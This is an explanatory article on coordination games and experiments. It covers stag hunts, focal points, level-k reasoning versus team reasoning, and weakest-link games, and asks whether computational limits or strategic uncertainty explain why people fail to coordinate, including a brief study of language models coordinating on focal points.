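# Coordination games and whether computational limits explain failures to coordinate

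## What a coordination game is and what would count as a computational explanation

A coordination game is a situation in which people do better if their choices match, and in which there is more than one way to match. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Firms gain from sharing a technical standard, whichever standard it is. Depositors in a sound bank do well if they all leave their money in, but each has good reason to withdraw if the others are about to. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has covered such situations since the 1950s. Since about 1990, economists have also studied them in laboratory experiments with real money at stake.

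People often coordinate better than standard theory can explain, but they also fail, quite reliably in some games. One group of explanations attributes the failures to mental limits: people think only a few steps ahead, misjudge quantities, forget, or face problems that nobody could solve in the time available. The rival view is that a perfect reasoner would do no better, because the failures come from uncertainty about what the other person will do.

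### Four basic games

In a payoff table, one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the row player's payoff comes first in each cell. The drivers are playing a pure coordination game, in which the options differ only in name.

| Pure coordination | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. This definition gives no reason to prefer one equilibrium over the other.

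Hi-Lo adds one difference: matching on one of the options pays both players more.

| Hi-Lo | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Most people would pick High immediately, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why they are right. High is the best choice for a player who expects the partner to choose High. But the partner's choice depends on the same kind of expectation, and the definition of equilibrium gives neither player a reason to expect High in the first place. Both choosing Low is also an equilibrium, because a player whose partner chooses Low earns 5 by choosing Low and nothing by choosing High.

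In Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. For example, a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the concert and the other prefers the film.

| Battle of the Sexes | Concert | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Film | 0, 0 | 5, 10 |

The stag hunt comes from an example Rousseau used in 1755 to discuss the origins of the social contract. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone.

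| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

### The stag hunt in numbers

Suppose a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag is then worth 4p on average, and hunting hare is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Stag is better when 4p exceeds 2 + p, which happens when p is above 2/3. A hunter who is 60 percent confident that the other will hunt stag should therefore hunt hare, even though both would prefer to share the stag.

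In this game, one equilibrium is payoff dominant and the other is risk dominant. Hunting stag together is payoff dominant because it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Hunting hare is risk dominant, which in a symmetric two-choice game means that it is the best action when the other player is equally likely to choose either one. At p = 1/2, the expected payoff is 2.5 for hare and 2 for stag. The basin of attraction of stag is a finer measure than risk dominance. It is the largest probability of the other player hunting hare at which a player is still willing to hunt stag, and in this game it is 1/3.

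The hunters can doubt what the other will choose even if the payoff table is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This doubt is called strategic uncertainty. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, points out that traditional equilibrium analysis assumes it away by in effect crediting players with complete models of each other's decisions. Strategic uncertainty can be measured, though. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, elicited the guaranteed sum people would accept in place of playing a stag hunt, and compared it with the sums they would accept in place of lotteries with the same possible payoffs and either known or unknown odds.

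Payoff dominance is a poor guide to what people do. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) had students play sixteen different stag hunts side by side for fifteen periods, with a new partner each period. In the game whose basin was 1/3, 44 percent chose stag in the first period and 10 percent in the last. Across the sixteen games, subjects chose stag more often when the basin was larger, and this relationship strengthened with experience. In a parallel treatment, the researchers paid subjects in chances of winning a fixed prize, which is meant to neutralise attitudes to risk. This made no significant difference by the last period, so risk aversion does not explain why subjects departed from payoff dominance.

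Risk dominance predicts behavior better, but it has exceptions too. Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects, and in some sessions everyone had settled on stag by the eighth period although hare was risk dominant. Context also matters. In one of their games, with a basin of about 0.38, stag hunting fell from 47 to 20 percent when subjects had sixteen games on the screen, but rose to high levels among subjects who played only that game. To test whether mental load explained the difference, the researchers kept to one game at a time but made it more complex, with five options and five equilibria instead of two. Subjects behaved much as they had in the simple version. Either complexity did not cause the difference, or it was a kind of complexity that extra options do not create.

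### Two ways to fail

Devetag and Ortmann (2006) note in *When and Why?*, a survey of the laboratory evidence, that "coordination failure" has two meanings. One is mismatch, where the players aim at different equilibria and reach none. The other is settling on an inefficient equilibrium, one that is worse for every player than some other equilibrium. Pure coordination games allow only mismatch, which is also the danger in Battle of the Sexes, since each match is one player's favourite. The stag hunt allows both failures, and reducing one can increase the other. When 44 percent of the students hunted stag, a randomly drawn pair would mismatch about 49 percent of the time and both hunt hare 31 percent of the time. As the students learned and the share hunting stag fell to 10 percent, mismatches would drop to 18 percent, but 81 percent of pairs would end up in the worse equilibrium.

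The frequency of failure depends heavily on which games experimenters pick. Early experiments made the inefficient kind of failure seem normal, but Devetag and Ortmann conclude that it is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Neither view establishes a general rate, because older experiments tended to use games in which stag is hard to sustain. Hare was risk dominant in 14 of the 18 treatments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled.

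### Five limits

The limits that might lie behind these failures differ a good deal in kind.

- People take only a few steps of reasoning about one another ("she expects me to expect her to...").
- Reasoning has a cost. One more step of thought takes effort, and a person may stop when the likely gain is too small to repay it; some theorists model this by having players choose machines and pay for their running time.
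- Perception is noisy. People read or recall a quantity with some random error even when it is in plain view, which makes them a little like the players in global games, who each receive a slightly different private signal of the payoffs.
- Memory is short. Theorists often represent a player in a repeated game as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and count the states to measure how much the strategy must remember.
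- Some problems are too hard for anyone to compute. As Halpern, in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, recounts, deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that pays every player at least a given amount is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

The standard model of players who reason in only a few steps is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, in the simplest version by picking at random. Level 1 plays the best response to level 0, level 2 plays the best response to level 1, and so on. In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player compares an average of 5 from High with 2.5 from Low and picks High, as does every higher level. In the 4/0/3/2 stag hunt, level 1 expects a partner who picks at random and chooses hare. Level 2 expects hare and also chooses hare, as does every higher level. Reasoning beyond level 1 therefore doesn't change the choice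 in either game, but changing how level 0 plays can. If level-0 hunters chose stag because it offers the largest payoff in the table, every higher level would choose stag too.

That dependence is a problem because the starting point is the least settled part of the model. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, studied it through the messages that teammates exchange before choosing. In the beauty contest, where the winner is whoever guesses closest to a set fraction of the average guess, people's beliefs about level-0 players matched what those players did. In a variant of the 11–20 game, another standard test, beliefs and behaviour diverged, and both departed from the usual assumption about level 0. There is stronger evidence for the steps of reasoning themselves. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying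 level-k reasoning in repeated games*, collected people's strategies in a repeated game and their beliefs about others' strategies. They classified a substantial fraction of subjects as level 1 or level 2, and found that cognitive ability and experience predicted the higher levels.

### When a limit explains a failure

Real players have most of these limits all the time, so finding one when coordination fails does little to show that it explains the failure. A limit explains a failure if relaxing it, with all else fixed, would reduce the failure. If an unlimited reasoner with the same doubts about others would also have failed, the limit is not the explanation.

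The hunter who is 60 percent confident in the other illustrates the test. This hunter expects 2.4 from stag and 2.6 from hare, and unlimited thinking time would not change that comparison. More thought also could not show that 60 percent is too low. Hunting hare is a sensible reply to somebody who will probably hunt hare, so even common knowledge that both hunters are rational does not rule it out. Strategic uncertainty is therefore enough to explain why the hunters end up with hare, without any limit on their reasoning.

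Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, came close to running the test on people. They used an asymmetric variant of the stag hunt. Player A can take a safe 9.75 or rely on player B, which earns A 10 if B makes the efficient choice and only 3 if B does not. When A relies on B, B earns 5 from the efficient choice and 4.75 from the other, so B has no monetary reason to let A down. Some A players faced a human B. Others faced a computer program that always made the efficient choice, and were told this in bold type in their instructions. A players relied on a human partner 49 percent of the time and on the program 77 percent of the time, so removing doubt about the partner closed a little over half of the gap to full efficiency. Such doubt cannot account for the remaining 23 points, which a limit in A's own reasoning or attention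 may explain.

The 49 percent is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it seems. Relying on B gives a higher expected payoff than the safe choice only if B comes through more than about 96 percent of the time (6.75 divided by 7), and the human B players did so 81 percent of the time. A reasoner with no computational limits who knew that figure would have taken the safe payoff every time.

In two of their four games, Hanaki and colleagues also gave participants a pattern-completion test of reasoning. With human partners, high scorers relied on B in 5.8 rounds out of ten and low scorers in 5.0, and the difference between ability groups was not significant. With the program, the figures were 8.8 and 5.4. Better reasoning went with more efficient play only when there was no doubt about what the partner would do. The groups were small, and because ability was not randomly assigned, high scorers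 may differ in other ways, such as how far they believe written instructions. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if strategic uncertainty were the first obstacle to coordination and the effect of limits on reasoning became visible only once that uncertainty was removed.

B's slips cost B money, and A was cautious in response to them. If the slips came from a limit on B's reasoning, then B's limit caused A's failure, and relaxing A's limits would never reveal it. Anyone testing a computational explanation therefore has to specify whose limit is being relaxed.

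A computational limit may also help players coordinate. A player in Hi-Lo who saves effort by treating the partner as a coin-flipper picks High at once, while a player who insists on deducing the partner's choice from rationality alone has no starting point. Short memory has a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Halpern describes a proof that if two automata play this game for a known number of rounds, n, and each has at least 2^(n−1) states, the only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. With far fewer states, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate in almost every round.

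*A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Account of Human Coordination Strategies* (Nobandegani and Shultz, 2020) discusses an experiment by Belloc and colleagues in which some people had ten seconds to decide in each of four stag hunts and others had no such limit. Those with time to deliberate chose the safe option more often, so relaxing the limit moved people away from the outcome that was best for everyone.

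### Doing the best one can

Many researchers who take these limits seriously hypothesize that people do the best they can with the computation available to them, rather than concluding that people are irrational. In artificial intelligence, this standard is called bounded optimality. The 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* applies it to an agent's program rather than to each action, because a standard for actions may require behavior that no program could produce.

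*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes two ways to model computational limits. The first lowers an agent's utility for the computation it does. For example, suppose someone can win $1,000 by saying correctly whether a large number is prime, lose $1,000 by answering wrongly, or take $1 for passing. Most people without a computer should pass, even though the answer follows from logic alone. The second approach has no such penalty but caps computation, usually by limiting the number of states in an automaton.

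Computational explanations are appealing partly because they make sense of familiar biases as reasonable ways to save effort. Suppose a person must guess a hidden fact from a series of signals, each more likely right than wrong, and each taking a little effort to absorb. As evidence accumulates, the next signal becomes less useful, until it is no longer worth the effort. The person then stops listening and keeps the answer that the early signals favoured. Suppose two people with slightly different initial leanings see the same evidence, which favours one answer early and the other, more strongly, later. One may stop early and keep the first answer, while the other continues and reaches the opposite one. Neither has made a mistake, given the effort it takes to absorb each signal.

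The hypothesis could also help people design better mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of rules, messages or payments that a designer chooses to steer people towards a desired outcome. If people respond to computational limits in an orderly way, the designer can plan for the response. The US National Science Foundation funded a Cornell project on the hypothesis from 2017 to 2022. The project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists better mechanisms among the hoped-for results and gives preventing poaching as an example.

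Nobandegani and Shultz applied the hypothesis to coordination games. Their simulated players judge each option from a single mental sample of what might happen, and reason at level 1 under time pressure and at level 2 without it. Across thirteen stag-hunt-type games from earlier experiments, the model's choice rates had a correlation of 0.88 with those of human subjects, and the model reproduced the shift towards safety under deliberation. That is a good fit for such a simple model, but Nobandegani and Shultz assumed the link between time and levels instead of measuring it, and they left out one game whose results conflicted with another experiment. The shift also depends on the sampling noise, because going from level 1 to level 2 changes nothing in a symmetric stag hunt when players choose exact best responses. The close fit shows that computational limits could have produced the behaviour,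 but not that people without those limits would have behaved differently.

A looser worry is that almost any behaviour is optimal under some cost of thinking. Halpern and colleagues deliberately leave the cost function open so that it can represent many different intuitions. This helps the theory but makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless someone measures the costs separately. Coordination games add another difficulty. The prime-number problem has a right answer that a person could find with enough computation, but in a stag hunt the best choice depends on what the other hunter will do, and that hunter may also be trying to predict the first one's choice.

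## Naming the same thing without talking

People can often predict in seconds what someone who is trying to predict them will do, even though the task seems endless. The economist Thomas Schelling described examples in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), based on questions he informally asked people. In one, two strangers each write "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they write the same word. Of the 42 people who answered, 36 wrote heads. In another, two people have to meet in New York but have not agreed on a place. The most common choice was Grand Central Station.

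Heads and Grand Central are focal points, which are equilibria that players expect each other to choose because they stand out, often for reasons unrelated to payoffs. Heads, for example, comes first in the phrase "heads or tails". Standard theory leaves such facts out. As Bardsley and Ule recount in *Focal points revisited* (2017), Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection implies that perfectly rational players facing n options that differ only in name would match with probability 1/n.

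People with ordinary limits on their reasoning therefore do better here than the theory's perfect reasoners, which raises the question of whether those limits help them.

### How often two people would match

The coordination index is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If n people answer, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the numbers who gave each answer, then

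index = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + ...] / [n(n − 1)]

For Schelling's coin question, the index is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1,290 / 1,722, so two of these people would match about 75 percent of the time, against 50 percent if everyone answered at random. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options, so that random answers score about 1 on any question. The coin question scores 1.5. As answers concentrate on one option, the index rises slowly at first and then steeply. A 60–40 split between two answers gives a match 52 percent of the time, and an 80–20 split gives 68 percent.

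Schelling's results leave open whether people were coordinating, since most people might say "heads" whenever someone mentions a coin. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden addressed this in 1994 with a controlled replication that paid people for matching, and they also collected answers from people who had no reason to match. Bardsley and Ule report that people trying to name the same number as a partner tended to choose 1, which was not the favourite among people who could name any number they liked, so trying to match changed people's answers to at least that question.

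### Two explanations of focal points

In cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative of level-k reasoning, each level of player responds to a mixture of all the levels below it. When the choice is between labels, the lowest level is what people would pick without thinking. Suppose that 40 percent of people asked for any colour would say "blue", 35 percent would say "red", and the rest would name various other colours. A level-1 player who wants to match them says "blue" because it has the best chance of matching. A level-2 player expects a mixture of unthinking and level-1 answers, which leans even more towards blue, and also says "blue". One step of thought turns a weak leaning into near-unanimity, and further steps don't change the answer.

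In team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?", looks for the rule that would be best if both followed it, and follows it without first predicting the other's choice. Suppose two people must name the same car from Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. They always match if both follow the rule "choose the ordinary brand", but only a third of the time if both follow "choose a luxury brand", because they must then pick among three at random. Team reasoners therefore say Ford, even if both would rather own a Ferrari. Ford was the most common answer in an experiment that Mehta, Starmer and Sugden published with Nicholas Bardsley in 2010.

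The two theories disagree about the role of mental limits. In cognitive hierarchy theory, people coordinate because they reason from a naive starting point and stop after a step or two. Team reasoning drops the usual assumption that people choose as individuals, but it doesn't require any limit on their ability to think.

The Ford result doesn't rule out cognitive hierarchy theory, because a version of that theory predicts it too. Suppose level-0 players see two categories, "the ordinary brand" and "a luxury brand", and choose between them at random. A level-1 player would then match a level-0 player half the time by saying Ford, but only a sixth of the time by naming a particular luxury brand.

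### The Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments

Bardsley and his three co-authors tried to tell the theories apart by giving people the same lists of options under three sets of instructions. Pickers simply chose an option. Guessers tried to guess what a picker had chosen, and earned money if they were right. Coordinators tried to choose the same option as another coordinator. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, coordinators should favour the same option as guessers, because a level-1 coordinator is in effect guessing what a picker would choose. Under team reasoning, coordinators can settle on an option that hardly anyone would pick or guess.

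The researchers ran the experiment in Amsterdam and in Nottingham, with fourteen questions in each city. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, reprint the average normalised scores:

| | Pickers | Guessers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In both cities, pickers agreed with one another little more often than they would have by chance. In Nottingham, guessers agreed with one another almost as much as coordinators did, as cognitive hierarchy theory would suggest. The options in one question were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Two pickers would have matched 24 percent of the time, two guessers 55 percent and two coordinators 58 percent. Guessers and coordinators strongly favoured Florida, whereas the rule "choose the odd one out" would have led to Ontario,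 the only option outside the United States.

In Amsterdam, coordinators agreed far more than guessers, and their most common choices often differed from the guessers'. This is hard to explain if coordinators were only responding to what others would pick, and it favours team reasoning.

The most likely reason for the conflict is that the experiments used different labels. As Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden explain in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (2017), the focal options in Amsterdam tended to be odd ones out. Nottingham's lists included obviously popular options, such as Florida or, for times of the week, Saturday night. People can coordinate by guessing the popular favourite or, if there isn't one, by choosing the one option that is clearly different from the rest.

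A second set of games in the same experiments suggests that these habits spread from one task to another. In a typical example, four of the five options paid 10 each for a match, the fifth paid 9, and the labels didn't help distinguish the four. If both players aim for "a 10", they match a quarter of the time and earn 2.5 on average, but if both choose the 9, they always earn 9. Team reasoning therefore leads to the 9. A level-1 player, who assumes the partner picks at random, expects 10/5 from a 10 and 9/5 from the 9, and so takes a 10. Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, but choices in Nottingham were spread about evenly over all five options, which neither theory predicts. Bardsley and his co-authors suspected that the Amsterdam questions had put people in the habit of looking for the odd one out, and concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision.

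Cognitive hierarchy theory could explain why people coordinate on odd ones out if unthinking (level-0) players were themselves drawn to them. But people also coordinate on labels with unpleasant associations, such as the only sad face among smiling ones, which seem unlikely to attract someone who is just picking. Faillo and colleagues add that a theory that allows any behaviour at level 0, including team reasoning, no longer explains much.

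### A game that separates the theories

Bardsley and Ule tested a version of cognitive hierarchy theory in which level-0 players choose at random. In Hi-Lo, assuming that one's partner chooses at random leads to High, but this argument has a logical flaw. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, point out that if the argument were valid, a rational partner would follow it too, and would then choose High for certain instead of at random. The argument works only for someone who stops reasoning before noticing this. More than 96 percent of people choose High, but team reasoning also leads to High, so we can't tell from that figure whether they assume a random partner.

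Bardsley and Ule therefore used a game in which the two kinds of reasoning lead to very different choices. Each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 10. Both players win that amount if the numbers match, and both lose the larger number if they don't. The pair does best if both choose 10. But against a partner who picks at random, choosing 10 loses 8.0 on average, because the numbers differ nine times out of ten and each mismatch loses 10. Choosing 2 or 3 loses only 5.2 on average, the smallest expected loss of any choice.

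In the experiment, 44 people in Amsterdam played this game, and 64 percent chose 10. Only 7 percent chose 2 or 3. When players knew that a computer was picking their partner's number at random, the share choosing 10 fell to 14 percent. So most people saw the danger of choosing a high number with a random partner, but they did not treat a human partner as random. Their confidence was justified, since choosing 10 against this group would have won about 2.7 on average.

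People did not respond especially well to randomness. Against the random partner, they most often chose 1, which is never quite the best choice. But 1 loses 5.3 on average, only 0.1 more than 2 or 3, so the mistake made little difference, and exactly 2 or 3 was a demanding prediction. The large shift away from 10 is better evidence than the precise numbers people chose instead.

Bardsley and Ule then made the task harder, on the theory that people who doubt their partner's ability might play safe. They kept the penalties but changed the rewards, so that players had to do some arithmetic to find the best match:

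- In the easiest version, prime numbers paid their full value and other numbers paid half, which makes 7 the best match.
- In the middle version, only the number equal to 8!/7! paid its full value. That number is 8, since 8! is 8 × 7!.
- In the hardest version, only the x for which 9 to the power x is 59,049 paid its full value. That is 5, and every other match paid 4.

The best match was still the most common choice when it moved from 10 to 7, 8 and 5, at 46, 50 and 50 percent respectively. So people probably had not chosen 10 earlier merely because it is a prominent number.

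The same people then played with a computer choosing the partner's number, knowing that it would choose the best match for the pair. Across the three versions, 44 of 90 people chose the best match with the computer, the same number as with a human partner. In the stag-hunt variant that Hanaki and colleagues studied, by contrast, a reliable computer partner made efficient play much more common. The remaining failures in the number game look like a computational limit: many people could not, or did not bother to, work out the answer.

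There was also some sign of strategic caution. Of the 35 people who changed their number between the two conditions, 26 had chosen a lower one with the human, and this tendency was stronger in the harder versions. But only 7 percent of people followed the pattern that the theory had led Bardsley and Ule to expect, playing a low number with a human and finding the best match with the computer. Everyone played the human version first, so practice may have affected the comparison, and the three versions may not have differed much in difficulty.

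Players who got the arithmetic right also lost out because others did not. In the middle version, half of the players missed the 8, so someone who chose it would have roughly broken even against the group.

Difficulty may matter more in other games. Colman and colleagues compared several theories in games without an obvious best outcome. They found that level-1 reasoning tended to be the most common, especially in the more complicated games, although team reasoning appeared in both simple and complicated ones. People often seemed to be avoiding the worst payoff. Faillo and colleagues suspect that the larger payoff tables in these experiments were too demanding for the subjects.

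### Small conflicts of interest

Focal points become much weaker when the players disagree slightly about which option is better to match on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had students at the University of Chicago choose between the Sears Tower, a famous local landmark, and the lesser-known AT&T Building. When both players earned the same amount from matching on either building, most pairs coordinated on the Sears Tower. When matching on each building paid a different player slightly more, the tower's advantage disappeared. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports that a payoff difference of two percent pushed coordination below the level of random choice.

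Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich explained this with level-k reasoning. They assumed that level-0 players lean towards whichever option pays them more and use the label only to break ties. Suppose Ann earns $5.10 from a match on the Sears Tower and $5 from a match on the AT&T Building, while Bob's payoffs are the other way round. Level-1 Ann expects Bob to lean towards the AT&T Building. If she thinks the chance that he chooses it is above 5.10/10.10, or about 50.5 percent, she should choose it too. Level-1 Bob makes the same calculation and chooses the Sears Tower, so they fail to match. At level 2, Ann expects Bob to choose the Sears Tower and Bob expects Ann to choose the AT&T Building, so each chooses the building that pays them more and they fail to match again.

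If a share q of players choose their own favourite, two players match with probability 2q(1 − q). This is at most one half, and well below that if most players are at the same level. When the payoffs are equal, the same theory predicts success, because level-0 players then follow the label and every higher level copies them.

Isoni and colleagues tested the effect of conflict in a different setting. They had 118 students claim discs on a grid, where each player had a home square and both earned nothing if they claimed the same disc. The focal solution was for each player to take the disc nearer home. When the discs were equally valuable, 86 percent of players claimed only the near one, and two players chosen at random would have avoided a clash 80 percent of the time. When the players had conflicting preferences, the rate fell to 58 percent for discs worth £10 and £11, and to 52 percent for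 discs whose values differed by roughly £10. In both conflict cases, the rate was 47 percent if neither disc was nearer. The focal point therefore still helped, contrary to the strict level-k account, but much less than when the discs were equally valuable.

Some details fit the level-k account well. With values of £10 and £11, only 42 percent of the players who claimed a single disc took the one they preferred. Van Elten and Penczynski, whom Isoni and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence. They inferred how people were reasoning from the messages those people sent to other players, and found more level-k reasoning in Battle of the Sexes and more team reasoning in pure coordination games.

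Isoni and colleagues hoped that hiding the payoffs would restore the focal point, since people outside the laboratory rarely know exactly what an outcome is worth to someone else. It did so only partly. When players knew that their interests might conflict but saw no values, the success rate was 64 percent with the smaller gap and 62 percent with the larger one. When each player saw only their own values, it was 52 and 51 percent. This private information could not help them coordinate, and they would have done better to ignore it, but many chose the disc that was worth more to them.

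People can sometimes coordinate on a focal point even when their interests conflict. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich also used games with three options, shown as slices of a pie, one in a different colour. When the distinctive slice paid both players 5 and the others paid 6 to one player and 5 to the other, 90 percent chose the distinctive slice. When the distinctive slice paid one player 7 and the other 5, only 29 percent chose it. Equal payoffs seem to make it easier for people to think as a pair.

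Faillo and colleagues found similarly large swings among 126 students in Trento, who played eighteen games whose options had no distinctive labels. In one game, the options paid the two players 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 8. The third option was best for a pair of team reasoners because it was the only one the players could single out, but 5.6 percent chose it. In another game, the third option paid both players 9, and 69 percent chose it. Level-k reasoning predicts that nobody above level 0 would choose it in either game. Team reasoning correctly predicted the direction of people's choices in eleven of the eighteen games, and level-k reasoning did so in twelve. Most of the students behaved like level-k reasoners in some games and like team reasoners in others, so a fixed limit on each person's steps of reasoning cannot explain the pattern.

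### Whether more reasoning would help

One step of reasoning from a shared starting point is enough for people to coordinate when payoffs are equal, but the same kind of reasoning leads them to choose different options when payoffs differ slightly. Stopping too soon does not cause this failure, because Ann and Bob choose different options at levels 2 and 3 as well as level 1.

The failure may instead come from a different limit. Isoni and colleagues assume that people use either focal-point reasoning or level-k reasoning in a given game, and expect their partner to use the same one, because combining the two takes too much mental effort. Without that limit, players might coordinate. Suppose Bob thinks that 2 percent of people in Ann's position simply follow the label and that the rest are equally likely to choose either building. The Sears Tower then has a 51 percent chance of matching, which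 is enough to make it Bob's better choice despite the lower payoff. Ann already prefers it, so they coordinate. The limit would be a computational explanation of the failure, but Isoni and colleagues assumed it to fit earlier results and did not measure it.

The evidence on extra thinking time or effort is thin. Aharon and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people coordinate better on focal points when they can reason more. They gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than twenty language models, and varied the reasoning effort of two open-weight models from OpenAI. More effort did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, which did not help because the experimenters had shuffled the order.

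Similarity between the players mattered more. A mixed group of seven models did clearly worse than humans at coordinating on the Nottingham questions, but the Llama models in the group scored 2.50 when paired only with one another, above the human score of 2.18. Telling the mixed group to answer as people from Nottingham who were paired with someone else from there raised its score to at least the human level. With this instruction, the models almost always chose Saturday night on the question about times of the week.

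## The weakest-link game, where large groups sink to the worst outcome

In the weakest-link game, also called the minimum-effort game, one equilibrium is best for everyone and easy to spot, yet large groups reliably end up in the worst one. People trying to name the same thing can fail because nothing stands out or because they prefer different matches, but neither problem arises here. Crawford compares the game to a faculty meeting that cannot start until every member has arrived. They would all like to start on time, but nobody wants to wait, so each tries to arrive just when the last colleague does. Everyone arriving on time is an equilibrium, because nobody has a reason to change, and so is everyone arriving ten minutes late.

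Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, turned this situation into an experiment. Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking. In each round, a student earned, in dollars,

pay = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Three of the seven levels show how this works:

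| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A student who then goes one step higher pays 0.10 more without raising the minimum, while a student who goes one step lower saves 0.10 but loses 0.20 because the minimum falls. The game therefore has seven equilibria, and everyone earns 0.10 more with each step up the scale.

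Crawford (1991) summarises the results in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. First-round choices varied widely. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest effort, and within ten rounds 72 percent of the students had reached effort 1. Announcing everyone's choices instead of just the lowest seems to have made little difference.

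Some of the groups then played with free effort, which made 7 at least as good as any other choice whatever the others did. In the first round 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. When the experimenters restored the cost of effort, 84 percent of the students dropped to effort 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood the payoff table and wanted a high minimum, so confusion about the rules is not a good explanation for the collapse.

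Pairs behaved differently from large groups with the same costs and payoffs. When students kept the same partner, 90 percent reached effort 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

### Why size matters

One more unit of effort costs 0.10 and earns 0.20 if the minimum rises with it. It is worth choosing only if the probability that everyone else will also go at least that high is above 1/2. Suppose the others act independently, and each goes that high with probability q. In a group of n people, the condition is

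q^(n−1) > 1/2

| Group size | How reliable each other person must be |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 9 | 92% |
| 15 | 95% |

Someone who thinks each of the others is 90 percent likely to choose 7 should choose 7 in a pair. In a group of 15, the chance that all fourteen others choose 7 is only 23 percent, so the same person should choose a lower number. Doubt about what others will do is enough to explain the lower choice, even if no one's reasoning is limited.

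More generally, a player's best choice is the median of what they expect the lowest effort among the others to be. If efforts are spread evenly from 1 to 7, the best choice is 4 in a pair but 1 in a group of 15, because the chance that all fourteen others choose at least 2 is only 12 percent. In randomly matched pairs, the best choice is therefore the median of the population's choices, so players already choosing it have no reason to move. This may be why Crawford found no trend in that treatment.

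The assumption that others act independently matters. A player who expects the others to think alike, with a 60 percent chance that they all choose 7 and a 40 percent chance that they all choose 1, should choose 7 in a group of any size. Larger groups do worse because people see each additional member as a separate source of doubt.

Effort can also decline without players doing this calculation. Crawford uses evolutionary stability, a concept from biology, to show why. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone uses it, it earns more than any rare alternative. In a simple version of the game with two effort levels, the lowest effort anyone chooses determines what everyone produces. High effort pays 2 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, and low effort always pays 1. If players meet in random pairs, a few people choosing low effort hardly affect the average payoff from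 high effort, so high effort is stable. But if everyone plays together, one person choosing low effort cuts the payoff from high effort to 0. People who copy what paid best in the last round will then end up choosing low effort.

Once a large group is at the bottom, it has little chance of recovering, because many people may be at the lowest level and all of them would have to move up together. In a pair, the player with the lower effort can raise the minimum alone. A lasting partnership also gives people a reason to risk a loss now for a later gain. Choosing 7 against a partner who chooses 1 costs 0.60 in that round, but if the partner then moves up to 7, both earn 0.60 more in every later round. People seem to see this from the start. Devetag and Ortmann describe a stag hunt experiment by Clark and Sefton in which 60 percent of subjects with a fixed partner made the risky choice in the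 first round, compared with 30 percent of those who would change partners.

A related experiment suggests that the collapse happens because pay depends on the minimum, not just because the group is large. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of nine play a similar game in which pay depended on the median effort. Almost every group converged on the median of its own first round. One low choice barely affects a median, so it gives the others little reason to lower their own. The comparison is imperfect because, as Devetag and Ortmann point out, the median game also had steeper penalties for choosing far from the group, including outright losses.

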